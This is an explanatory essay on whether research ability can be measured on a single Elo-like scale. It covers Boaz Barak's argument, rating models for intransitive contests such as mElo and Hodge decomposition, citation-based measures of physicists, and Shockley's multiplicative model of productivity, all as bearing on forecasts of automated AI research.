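# Whether research ability fits on one scale, and which research tasks can be automated

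## The claim that research ability is not one scale

Research ability is the ability to find out things that nobody knew before. Forecasters who ask when AI will automate research, especially AI research, often treat this ability as a single quantity. In their view, human researchers have more of it than AI systems, but the gap is closing. The familiar model for such a quantity is the Elo score in chess, which gives each player one number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. If research ability works like that, AI will overtake human researchers at everything at about the same time, but this doesn't follow if research draws on several separate abilities.

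In July 2023, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote that it was "dead wrong" to see AI research, or any research, as one-dimensional, so that one could sort people on an Elo-like scale. He made the remark in a comment under his own blog post *The shape of AGI*, citing 25 years of experience. He added that some aspects of AI research might be easier to automate and that researchers would certainly use AI for those, but he did not think human AI researchers would be obsolete any time soon.

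The comment makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that research ability has no single scale. This can be tested by checking whether researchers who excel at one part of the work also excel at the rest, and whether the same is true of AI systems. The second is that some parts of research are easier to automate. Testing this requires a task-by-task record of what AI already does. The third is a forecast that human researchers will keep their place. Whether they do depends on how fast AI improves at the tasks it does worst, and on how much of a project requires those tasks.

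Automation can be uneven even if there is only one ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Qin, Khan and Liu's notes on a lecture in Barak's Harvard course on AI safety, describes a model in which intelligence is a single function of time, I(t). It could be, for instance, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a fixed success rate and cost. Every task has a complexity X, and AI automates the task once I(t) reaches X, so less complex tasks are automated earlier. If the share of tasks with complexity above x falls off as x^(−c), and I(t) grows as exp(g·t), then the share still left to people at time t is exp(−c·g·t). A different order of difficulty for AI, in which it manages what people find hard but fails at what they find easy, would be evidence against a scale that people and machines share.

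The lack of a single scale does not protect anyone's job, because an AI system could surpass every living researcher on each of ten separate abilities.

### Barak's reasons, and a reader's reply

The post is about jobs in general. Barak argues that AI systems will be "incomparable" to people, with each better at some things, even after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this state may last longer than it takes to reach AGI. In a footnote, he defines AGI as a system that can do most job-related tasks at an above-median level for most current jobs that people can do remotely. Because this definition covers only most tasks in most of those jobs, it already allows for people to remain better at some things, which makes the thesis less bold than it sounds.

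He has two reasons. The first is that capabilities grow with the logarithm of computing power. By the estimate he uses, GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, and he judged the improvement to be like the difference between a high-school student and a college student. This argument is about speed and would hold even if ability fit on a single scale. The second reason is that no single number measures general intelligence, or even the intelligence that one job needs. A system at "50% human performance" has some skills above the human level and others far below it, and a larger model will improve each skill by a different amount.

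Oddly, the post opens with a cartoon in which capability is a single line that rises with computing power. A later figure partly explains this. It shows five S-shaped curves, each for a capability that emerges fairly abruptly, beside their average, which climbs gradually. A smooth overall trend could therefore come from five abilities or from one, and a forecaster who has only the average cannot tell which.

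Barak's most vivid evidence was tic-tac-toe. GPT-4 scored above the median in 20 AP exams, the American tests that can earn school pupils college credit, yet it lost at tic-tac-toe when he told it to play optimally, and did not recognise that it had lost. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, declared a draw after losing. The example shows only that GPT-4 in 2023 could pass exams yet fail to recognise a lost game of tic-tac-toe, two abilities that almost always go together in people. It is limited evidence about research ability today, because both models are three years old, Barak himself expected some of these kinks to disappear, and a few games of tic-tac-toe are very different from research.

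On LessWrong, where Barak had cross-posted the piece, a reader agreed that research is not one-dimensional but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader thought developers would probably build diverse teams of artificial researchers, much like existing schemes in which several instances of a language model debate or take on different personas. Barak answered that this can produce diverse styles, but not necessarily diverse capabilities. He said that telling a model to pretend to be an expert helps on some benchmarks, but with returns that soon diminish. GPT-4 failed to recognise a winning move even when he told it to play like the mathematician Terence Tao. The reader got the same failure with Code Interpreter, which let the model write and run programs, though the model had not tried to write any code. The reader thought better prompts might still do more if they supplied technical texts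 and examples of reasoning instead of a famous name. Barak replied that for a job that needs many skills, AI would for a long time beat the human average in some and fall short in others.

Barak's argument is the stronger one for personas, because copies of one model share their weights and so, very likely, their blind spots. His argument does not apply to a team whose members come from different training runs or have different tools, which a laboratory could build. Qin, Khan and Liu describe a class experiment that gives only a hint about how such a team would do, because it varied how the agents were connected but not their underlying abilities. Four presenters compared a single agent with two teams, one arranged as a binary tree and the other as a star. On a task of classifying medical data, the tree reached an accuracy of 0.916, the star 0.890 and the single agent 0.854, but each team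 used seven model calls and the single agent used one. On exploratory data analysis, where an agent must decide what to examine, all three did much worse than the presenters expected.

### What Barak has written since

Barak has not announced a retraction in the title of any of his latest blog posts, up to October 2026, but the content of his posts has shifted.

The most surprising passage is in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), where Barak discusses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Barak was struck by how closely a model's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, falling as tasks get longer. This lets him assign each task a difficulty (the logarithm of its length) and each model a skill level, so that a model "wins" against a task half the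 time when the two are equal. He compares this to the Elo scale and credits Jacob Hilton with the analogy.

Barak is using one number per model here, although in 2023 he called an Elo-like scale for researchers dead wrong. The two positions can coexist, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and its number compares models with tasks, while the 2023 comment was about comparing researchers with each other. But Barak also thinks models do worse on real work than on benchmarks, and suggests that this "messiness tax" may reduce the length of task they can handle by a constant factor. That assumes a single scale, because it treats messy work as a longer version of tidy work, when messy work might need an ability that tidy work never tests.

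He was more guarded about AI that improves AI. He thought it might lead to a singularity, a steeper trend or a one-time boost, or might just keep the existing exponential going. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggested that the curve was perhaps already bending upward as AI began to speed up its own development. In July, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) cited an OpenAI model that had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem, with a chain of thought that ran to 125 pages even in summary. He took this as a sign that the model can conceive and execute long-term plans. The same essay treats the misalignment of AI systems that do AI research as a level that rises or falls over time. A footnote concedes that a single level is a simplification because in practice there would be several dimensions, which extends his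 2023 reservation to misalignment.

Barak's position shifts most in *Math after AI* (August 2026), where his forecast that human researchers will stay becomes, in large part, an argument that they should. He writes that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is bound to be disappointed. He still opposes replacing human scholars with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon, but his reasons have little to do with gaps in AI's skills. One is that the benefits of curiosity-driven science arrive late and unpredictably, so nobody could verify in the near future that artificial communities were delivering the same value. In 1940, for example, the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory had no military use, but it was later used in public-key cryptography. Barak also holds that curiosity-driven science is good in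 itself.

### Why forecasters care

The idea that AI could take over its own development is old. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than people. The arrival of such a machine would be a single event only if people and machines could be ranked in a single order.

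A made-up example shows why it matters whether research ability is one scale. Suppose human researchers span 600 points from weakest to strongest, and AI starts level with the weakest and gains 300 points a year. After two years it has passed everyone. Now suppose research ability is two skills, each with the same human range and AI starting point. Execution is carrying out a specified plan by writing code, running experiments and producing measurements. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. If AI gains 300 points a year in execution and 60 in taste, it passes the best human at execution after two years and the best human at taste after ten. During the eight years in between, neither AI nor the best human at taste is better at both skills, so neither ranks above the other. If AI instead gained 250 points a year in taste, that period would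 last less than five months.

Several forecasters make such a split. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, concludes that all the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development, and that models may later become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of ideas if scaling trends continue. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, also separates the two abilities. In the summary by Qin, Khan and Liu, a model of January 2027 equals the top human experts at research engineering but has only the taste of a mediocre research scientist at a leading laboratory, and by September 2027 a successor is vastly superior to any human at AI research. These forecasters therefore disagree with Barak mainly about whether the slower-developing abilities trail the others by months or by many years, and less about whether there are several abilities.

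Other forecasts implicitly use a single scale. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective "workforces" of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems join them. Adding AI systems to a headcount makes sense if each additional system does roughly what an additional person would do. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor, though it adds that "we are not there yet". The share can reach 100% only if AI can do every part of the work.

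### Skills, tasks and the stages of a project

A reader who later reviewed *The shape of AGI* on LessWrong asked how one would split up "tasks" meaningfully. It helps to distinguish tasks from skills. A task is a unit of work with its own input and output, such as monitoring a training run. A skill, or ability, belongs to whoever does the work and is used in many tasks. Most tasks draw on several skills, and a machine may do a task without the skills that people use for it. Barak remarked in another reply to a reader that a $10 calculator calculates far better than highly intelligent people do unaided. Nobody infers from this that the calculator understands numbers.

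Autor (2026) points out in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that jobs are bundles of tasks and that the same task can play a different part in different jobs. He describes automation that removes the expertise from a job but may leave the labour, as in ride-hailing. He distinguishes this from collaboration, in which technology takes over the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. Which of these applies to research depends on which tasks AI takes over.

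An empirical research project has six stages: choose a question, design a study, implement it, run it, interpret the results and write them up. Suppose a researcher notices that small language models are bad at adding long numbers, and wonders whether they would do better if the training examples gave the digits in reverse, starting with the units, where carrying begins. Choosing this question over fifty others is the first stage, and the one that depends most on taste. The design compares two sets of models that differ only in digit order, with five random starting points each, and tests them on sums longer than any in the training data. Implementing it means writing one program to generate the sums and another to train the models. Running it means launching ten training runs, watching for crashes and collecting the scores.

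If reversing the digits improves the results, the researcher interpreting them has to work out whether the new digit order caused the improvement or whether reversal also changed how the software splits numbers into tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. If the tokens might be responsible, the project returns to design before anyone writes it up. Each stage includes many tasks, and some require a skill one wouldn't expect at that stage. For example, whoever writes the program that generates the sums has to notice that random numbers seldom produce a long chain of carries, which is a design judgement made during coding.

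## How an Elo score works and when one number is enough

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system to estimate the strength of chess players from their results. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, the predicted probability that i beats j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each win half their games. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win about 76% of the time (odds of roughly 3.2 to 1), and a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

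After every game, points pass from one player to the other:

new r_i = old r_i + K × (S − p_ij)

Here S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a half for a draw, and K sets the size of the step, often 16 or 32 points. With K at 32, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing. If that player wins 76% of such games, the gains and losses cancel out and the rating stays roughly the same.

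The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had proposed the idea behind the formula in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, every competitor has one fixed strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds. The model is a hypothesis about what produces the results, and Elo's update estimates the strengths one game at a time. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) describes the update as a form of gradient descent, in which each result shifts two ratings a little in the direction that would have made the result less surprising.

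Updating ratings game by game makes them depend on the order of the games. Suppose two new players start at 1500, play each other twice and win one game each. After the first game, the winner has 1516 points and the loser 1484, so the second result counts as a mild upset and moves 17.5 points instead of 16. The player who won the second game finishes about 3 points ahead, although their records are identical. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once avoids this. *SciArena* (2025), a platform on which voters choose between AI models' answers to questions about the scientific literature, calculates its ratings this way and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

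### Additivity is a stronger demand than transitivity

If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 points above C. A must then be 400 points above C and beat C about 91% of the time. The odds multiply (3.2 times 3.2 is about 10), so their logarithms add, a property called additivity. Transitivity requires only that A beat C more often than not, so 60% would be enough.

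The difference can distort even a simple ranking. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a game in which player 1 beats both of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. As long as both probabilities are above one half, the order is 1, 2, 3. But if γ is 55%, δ is 95% and all three play each other equally often, player 1 wins 55% of its games and player 2 wins 70%, because player 2 beats player 3 so often. Tang and colleagues prove that under an even schedule Elo ranks players by their overall win rate, so it ranks player 2 first. In this three-player game, that happens whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. One could defend that ranking as a summary of past results, but it predicts the wrong winner when players 1 and 2 meet.

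One rating per player is still enough to predict every winner in this game. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 work, with the higher-rated player winning each match. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that a game without ties is transitive exactly when such ratings exist. The paper also corrects Elo for transitive games by compressing the winning margins before calculating the ratings. A narrow advantage then counts nearly as much as a large one, so player 1 gets full credit for being ahead of both opponents.

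A scale of research ability could give only an order, which is enough to say who is better than whom, or it could also give meaningful distances. A forecast that AI gains 300 points a year relies on those distances, which have a fixed meaning only if the results are additive.

### Cycles and the zero-curl condition

Some sets of results give no consistent ranking. For example, three researchers might be scored from 1 to 3 in coding, experimental design and writing, with each contest going to whoever scores higher on two of the three skills. Ada has (3, 1, 2), Ben has (2, 3, 1) and Cleo has (1, 2, 3). Ada beats Ben on coding and writing, Ben beats Cleo on coding and design, and Cleo beats Ada on design and writing. Each wins one contest and loses one, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each researcher in every contest, even though the outcomes are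 certain.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities. For every three players i, j and k,

log(p_ij/p_ji) + log(p_jk/p_kj) + log(p_ki/p_ik) = 0

The left-hand side is the curl, a term from vector calculus. Ratings are like the heights of places in hilly country, and log-odds are like the climbs between them. Because each place has one height, the climbs and descents on any round trip must cancel out. If every leg of a loop were reported as uphill, no set of heights could fit the report.

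A player who beats an opponent 76% of the time has a 200-point Elo advantage over them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 76% of the time, the advantages around the loop add up to 600 points, but a single score per player requires them to add up to zero. If A instead beats C 60% of the time, an advantage of about 70 points, the sum is 200 + 200 − 70 = 330. The players now have a clear order of A, B, C, but the sum is still not zero, because this sum, the curl, measures any departure from additivity.

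Balduzzi and colleagues use a result from combinatorial Hodge theory to split any table of log-odds into ratings and a purely cyclic remainder. Each rating is the player's average advantage over everyone in the table. In the game where A beats C 60% of the time, A is rated about 90 points above B, and B about 90 above C. The remainder is an advantage of about 110 points for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. In the 76% cycle, the ratings are all zero, so the remainder equals the whole table.

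### Several skills can still make one score

Despite the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo, one number can be enough to describe several skills if every contest combines them in the same way. Suppose Dana has 600 points of execution and 200 of taste, and Emil has 200 and 400. If every contest weights the two skills equally, Dana's rating is 400 and Emil's is 300, so Dana should win 64% of the time. These two ratings predict everything that the four original scores predict. Other fixed weights work too. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, multiplying a list of skills by a fixed list of weights produces a single number, so the result is an ordinary Elo rating. The combination doesn't have to be a sum. If a project goes only as well as the weaker skill allows, the lower score can serve as the rating.

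A single number fails when the weight of each skill varies from task to task. Suppose execution has a weight of 80% in reproducing a published experiment and 20% in choosing a research question, and that Dana beats Emil in 83% of contests on the first task and 39% on the second. An Elo score fitted to equal numbers of both contests puts Dana 78 points ahead and predicts a 61% win rate on each task, which is off by 22 percentage points in both cases. The score also depends on the mix of contests, even when neither researcher's ability changes. Dana leads by about 230 points if nine contests in ten are reproductions, and Emil leads by about 50 if only one in ten is.

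Weights can also change with the opponent, as they did for Ada, Ben and Cleo. Each has a total of 6, so fixed equal weights would give them an even chance in every contest. But the rule counted leads and ignored their size, so Ben's two-point lead over Ada in design counted the same as her one-point lead in coding. This has the same effect as halving the weight on design when Ben meets Ada and restoring it when Ben meets Cleo.

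So to show that a single score is inadequate, Barak needs to show both that research draws on several abilities and that either their relative importance varies between tasks or results depend on who is matched against whom. Their relative importance probably does vary, since choosing a question takes much more taste than launching ten training runs.

### Ratings with more than one number

Since a fixed weighting collapses into Elo, a richer rating has to let the pairing matter. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, the method that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, gives each player an ordinary rating r and at least one extra pair of numbers (x, y). With one pair, the predicted probability is

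p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j + x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability, and one unit of r is about 174 Elo points. Swapping the two players reverses the sign of the extra term, as it should, because one player's advantage is the other's disadvantage. If (x, y) is a point on a plane, three players spaced evenly around a circle each have an advantage over the next one anticlockwise, which reproduces rock-paper-scissors. More pairs of numbers can capture more complicated patterns.

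Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs: Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Zen forms a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Match-up | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
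| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

mElo predicts the right winner in all three match-ups, while Elo gets two of them wrong. But mElo uses three numbers per program instead of one, so it was bound to fit the eight programs' results more closely.

Bertrand and colleagues set a harder test, in which they hid 20% of the match-ups in a range of games and predicted them from the rest. Their own method, the disc decomposition, did better on average than Elo, and better than mElo with fewer numbers per player. It drops the separate rating and uses only pairs of numbers:

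p_ij = σ(u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j)

Apart from borderline cases, a game that fits this formula is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. If it is transitive, each player's pair (u, v) can be rewritten as a strength s = u/v and a consistency v, and the formula becomes p_ij = σ(v_i·v_j·(s_i − s_j)). The stronger player is the favourite, and a highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the game with probabilities of 55% and 95%, strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0 with consistencies of 0.12, 3.4 and 1.7 reproduce all three results almost exactly and rank the players correctly.

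Most tables of results need several such pairs, of which at most one is transitive. Vadori and Savani found that, in rare cases, a game with a consistent order of players breaks up into cyclic parts only. The transitive part of mElo can also get the order wrong. A cyclic part in a fitted model therefore doesn't prove that any players actually beat each other in a circle.

### How cyclic real contests are

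Most of the evidence on cycles comes from games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players try to lose, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter each other. It narrows again at the highest level, where the outcome depends mostly on skill.

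To test this, they generated about 1,000 artificial players for most of the games by varying how far a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They recorded how each player did against every other and calculated a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. The strategies in that mixture formed the top group. The researchers then removed that group and repeated the calculation on the remaining strategies until none were left. In rock-paper-scissors, this method puts all three moves in one group, whereas a game whose strategies have a strict order has one strategy per group. In nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the groups were largest at middling skill levels.

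Blotto was an exception. In this game, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever takes more battlefields wins. The groups kept growing with skill, because stronger players have to mix more ways of dividing their soldiers. Ada, Ben and Cleo are in effect playing Blotto with six points spread over three skills. If the best researchers have more of every skill, they should be easier to rank than average ones, as in a spinning top. But cycles could persist even among the best if excelling at one skill leaves less time for the others. Evidence from games can't show which of these is true of research.

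A game can contain cycles that its players don't run into. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But the strategies in their proof use their early moves to signal which strategy they are, then win or lose according to a prearranged table, so no human would play them. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess, and found that chess was fully transitive once they restricted the data to pairs with more than 80 games against each other. In 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, play was less transitive than in chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

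Additivity holds up much less well than transitivity. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and votes between chatbots. They estimated ratings from one half of each dataset, fitted fresh ratings to the other half, and checked whether adding the first estimates improved predictions for that second half. If the model were true, the first estimates would not help, but they did in six datasets. In the other two, the chatbot votes and the card game Hearthstone, departures from the model showed up only when the researchers used cyclic terms like those in mElo. All eight results had p-values of 0.001 or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them.

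Yet Elo or one of two close relatives, which also give each player a single skill rating, made the best predictions in seven of the eight datasets. The main reason is a lack of data. In six of those seven, players averaged between 39 and 201 games each. A model with many numbers per player needs many games to estimate them well, and with too few, its estimation errors outweigh the errors from assuming a single skill. Models with more numbers per player predicted better for Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck averaged more than 4,600 games each. For the chatbots, the extra numbers did not improve predictions, even with about 23,000 votes per chatbot.

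Tang and colleagues also pooled eight variants of chess, including antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. This pool is closer to research, which also mixes different tasks. Among players with at least 10,000 games, ratings with several numbers predicted results better than Elo. Mixing variants may not fully explain this, since these ratings also did better than Elo on ordinary Go when the researchers kept only very active players.

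No researcher's career yields thousands of comparisons. With so little data, a single score could give the best available predictions even if research ability has many dimensions, so good predictions would be only weak evidence that research ability has just one.

### Ratings that depend on who meets whom

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever win probabilities are not additive, at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings. In the 76% cycle, the schedule changes the ranking even though the win probabilities stay the same. If A and C never meet, A ends up 200 points above B, and B 200 above C. If A and B never meet, B comes first, C second and A last. If all three pairs meet equally often, the players tie. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, as long as the schedule links all the players, there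 is exactly one set of final ratings and it is the best fit to the observed results, so the calculation settles as usual, with no sign that the ratings depend on the schedule.

The schedule can even make the weaker of two players rate higher. In an example from Tang and colleagues, player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only the weakest of the five players and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 plays player 4 and the strongest player, who nearly always wins. Player 3 ends up rated about 640 points above player 2. When the researchers simulated 10,000 games, the error bars of the two ratings were far apart, so the wrong order looked reliable.

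Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent's Elo rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. Researchers are also compared unevenly, because committees mostly compare people within one field. A ranking across two fields would depend on the few people whose work committees in both fields have judged.

### What a tester would check

Testing whether one number is enough for real researchers would require many comparisons of each pair. With ten comparisons, the Elo gap estimated from a 76% win rate has a standard error of about 130 points. The error around a triangle of three such pairs is about 220 points, so a curl of 300 could easily be chance. A hundred comparisons per pair would reduce the error around the triangle to about 70 points, but 100 researchers make 4,950 pairs, so testing them all would take 495,000 comparisons.

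With enough data, the tester could add up the log-odds around many triangles and see whether the totals differ from zero by more than chance allows. The tester could also hide some results and check whether using more than one number per person predicts them better. For research, the most direct check is to fit separate ratings for each type of task, such as designing studies or interpreting results, and see whether they rank people in the same order. If they do, changes in the weights matter little in practice. If cycles turn up, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) presents a model that separates strength from cycles and uses known characteristics of the competitors to explain the cycles, which for researchers might include field or training.

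The larger difficulty is that researchers rarely compete head to head. Two groups sometimes race for the same result, but most researchers work on different questions. One way round this is to treat tasks as the opponents, as Barak did with METR's time horizons. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the zero-curl condition applies here too. It means that one skill number per person and one difficulty number per task can explain a table of scores only if one person's lead over another is the same on every task. Capability indexes for AI make a similar assumption.

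The other way is to have judges compare pieces of work. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers one general model for both tournament results and judges' choices between two items. In research, the difference between the two matters because judges have their own priorities. Suppose three judges assess Ada, Ben and Cleo, and each cares about a single skill. The coding judge ranks them Ada, Ben, Cleo. The design judge ranks them Ben, Cleo, Ada, and the writing judge ranks them Cleo, Ada, Ben. Each judge's order is consistent, but a majority prefers Ada to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ada, which is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

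A cycle in judged comparisons, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may come from disagreement among the judges, which is familiar from peer review. Agreement can mislead too, since judges who all favour long papers or famous names will produce a consistent scale that measures length or fame. A tester should therefore record who judged each pair, and have the same judge compare all three pairs in any group of three.

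## Whether human researchers can be ranked on one scale

Researchers do not compete head-to-head, so any ranking of them has to start from records such as papers, citations and referees' scores. The strongest evidence for a single scale comes from citations.

### One number for a physicist's citations

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) covers 2,887 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals. Each had a career of at least 20 years and published at least ten papers, with at least one every five years. The study measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication.

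A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Most physicists published their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they published the most papers then. When researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing looked the same.

The researchers then tried a model with no differences in ability. Every paper drew its citations from the same lottery, and prolific physicists simply held more tickets. This model could not explain why the biggest hits went to physicists whose other papers also did well. So they gave each physicist a constant, Q:

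c = Q × p

Here c is a paper's number of citations after ten years, and p is the project's potential, which every physicist draws at random from the same distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so one can estimate log Q by averaging the logarithms of a physicist's citation counts and subtracting 0.92, the average of log p. Because of the logarithms, one famous paper barely changes the result.

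Luck matters more than Q for any single paper. The variance of log p is 0.93 and that of log Q is 0.21, so lasting differences between physicists account for only about 18% of the variation. If one physicist's Q is a standard deviation above another's, a random paper by the first has more citations than a random paper by the second about 63% of the time, equivalent to a lead of roughly 93 Elo points. With 20 papers from each, comparing their averages ranks the two physicists correctly about 93% of the time.

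Some gaps are much wider. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10, 3.3 and 1.5. By the same calculation, a random paper by the first gets more citations than a random paper by the third 92% of the time.

Q also changes little over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q between the first and second halves of the output of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than random ordering would produce. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, most-cited paper or h-index (the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each). Ranking them by number of papers did worst.

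Forecasts of individual careers were less reliable. When the model used a physicist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists. That share would be about 95% if the model had estimated its uncertainty correctly.

### What Q leaves out

Citation data contain only the product of Q and p, so Q includes anything that raises a physicist's citations year after year. Consistently choosing better questions raises Q, as does executing average questions better. A post at a famous university also raises it if papers from there attract more citations. Sinatra and colleagues write that they do not know how much Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community. In *New study*, a Northeastern University news article about the work, Sinatra said Q is "not a measure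 of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives the person's output.

The sample also excludes anyone who left physics after a few papers. The results held in six other disciplines and under looser selection rules, but these data still lacked young scientists who left early.

Even for these physicists, one number is not enough to describe a publication record. The fitted model also includes the number of papers, N, and the covariances imply a correlation of only about 0.34 between log Q and log N. A ranking by papers published would therefore differ a good deal from a ranking by citations per paper.

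Counting patents changes the order again. *Do extraordinary science and technology scientists balance their publishing and patenting activities?* looks at winners of the highest American medals for science and for technology. They ranged from people who mostly wrote articles, such as Paul Lauterbur, to people who mostly filed patents, such as Jack Kilby. Kilby helped invent the integrated circuit, but a ranking based on articles would place him low.

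### Early test scores and later careers

If general ability determined success in research, tests in childhood should predict it. The best-known attempt to find out is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and covers more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study found four of the cohorts by giving the SAT, a test for pupils near the end of high school, to seventh graders aged about 12 or 13. Many of them would have got nearly everything right on a test for their own age, but the SAT was hard enough to distinguish between them. The fifth cohort is graduate students in science and engineering, whom the study uses to check its findings.

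According to *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test*, Lubinski and colleagues found that children identified by such talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the rate of the general population.

But a doctorate is an entry qualification for research, and the comparison is with the general public, most of whom never try to get one. The children may also have benefited from special courses and from being told they were gifted. The result is good evidence that children with high early scores are more likely to become researchers, but much weaker evidence that those scores can rank researchers.

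Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, compares librarians' publishing with that of other fields and concludes that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time do not usefully explain who publishes more. This is compatible with the talent-search results, because nearly everyone with a doctorate would have scored well on the tests, and test scores cannot explain much of the difference in output among people who all score high.

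The gifted children also had different strengths. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study in which Benbow and Minor tested 144 gifted 13-year-olds, of whom 106 excelled in mathematical reasoning, 20 in verbal reasoning and 18 in both. The verbally gifted did better on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and the mathematically gifted did better on spatial ability, non-verbal reasoning and associative memory. A single score would not have shown these differences, though their size is uncertain because the verbal group had only 20 children.

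### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, pointed out that people differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. The ecologist Brian McGill discusses one of his explanations in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

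1. think of a good problem
2. manage to work on it
3. recognise a result worth having
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write well enough
6. make good use of criticism
7. find the determination to submit the paper
8. persist with the changes a journal asks for

(Shockley later promoted eugenics, and McGill sees the roots of those views in the paper. The arithmetic does not depend on them.)

If a researcher clears hurdle i with probability p_i, the rate of publication is proportional to the product p_1 × p_2 × … × p_8. Someone with a 50% chance at every hurdle publishes one idea in 256. Someone with a 75% chance at each, which is 50% better, publishes about one in ten, or about 25.6 (1.5^8) times as many. An advantage of only 63% at each hurdle produces a fiftyfold difference.

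A single serious weakness also greatly reduces the product. A researcher who is 50% better than average at seven hurdles but has a tenth of the average chance at the eighth publishes only 1.7 times as much as the average researcher. McGill concludes that it is better to be fairly good at everything than brilliant at some things and terrible at others.

Shockley's explanation fits the data, since multiplying many varying factors produces the skewed, roughly log-normal distribution he found. Other explanations fit too. McGill reports that Shockley also considered a single skewed quantity, mental power. Several of McGill's readers preferred cumulative advantage, in which early success brings money and attention that lead to more success. If people who were good at one hurdle were always good at the other seven, the eight abilities would amount to a single ability. Publication counts cannot show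 which explanation is right, because they include only the papers that cleared every hurdle.

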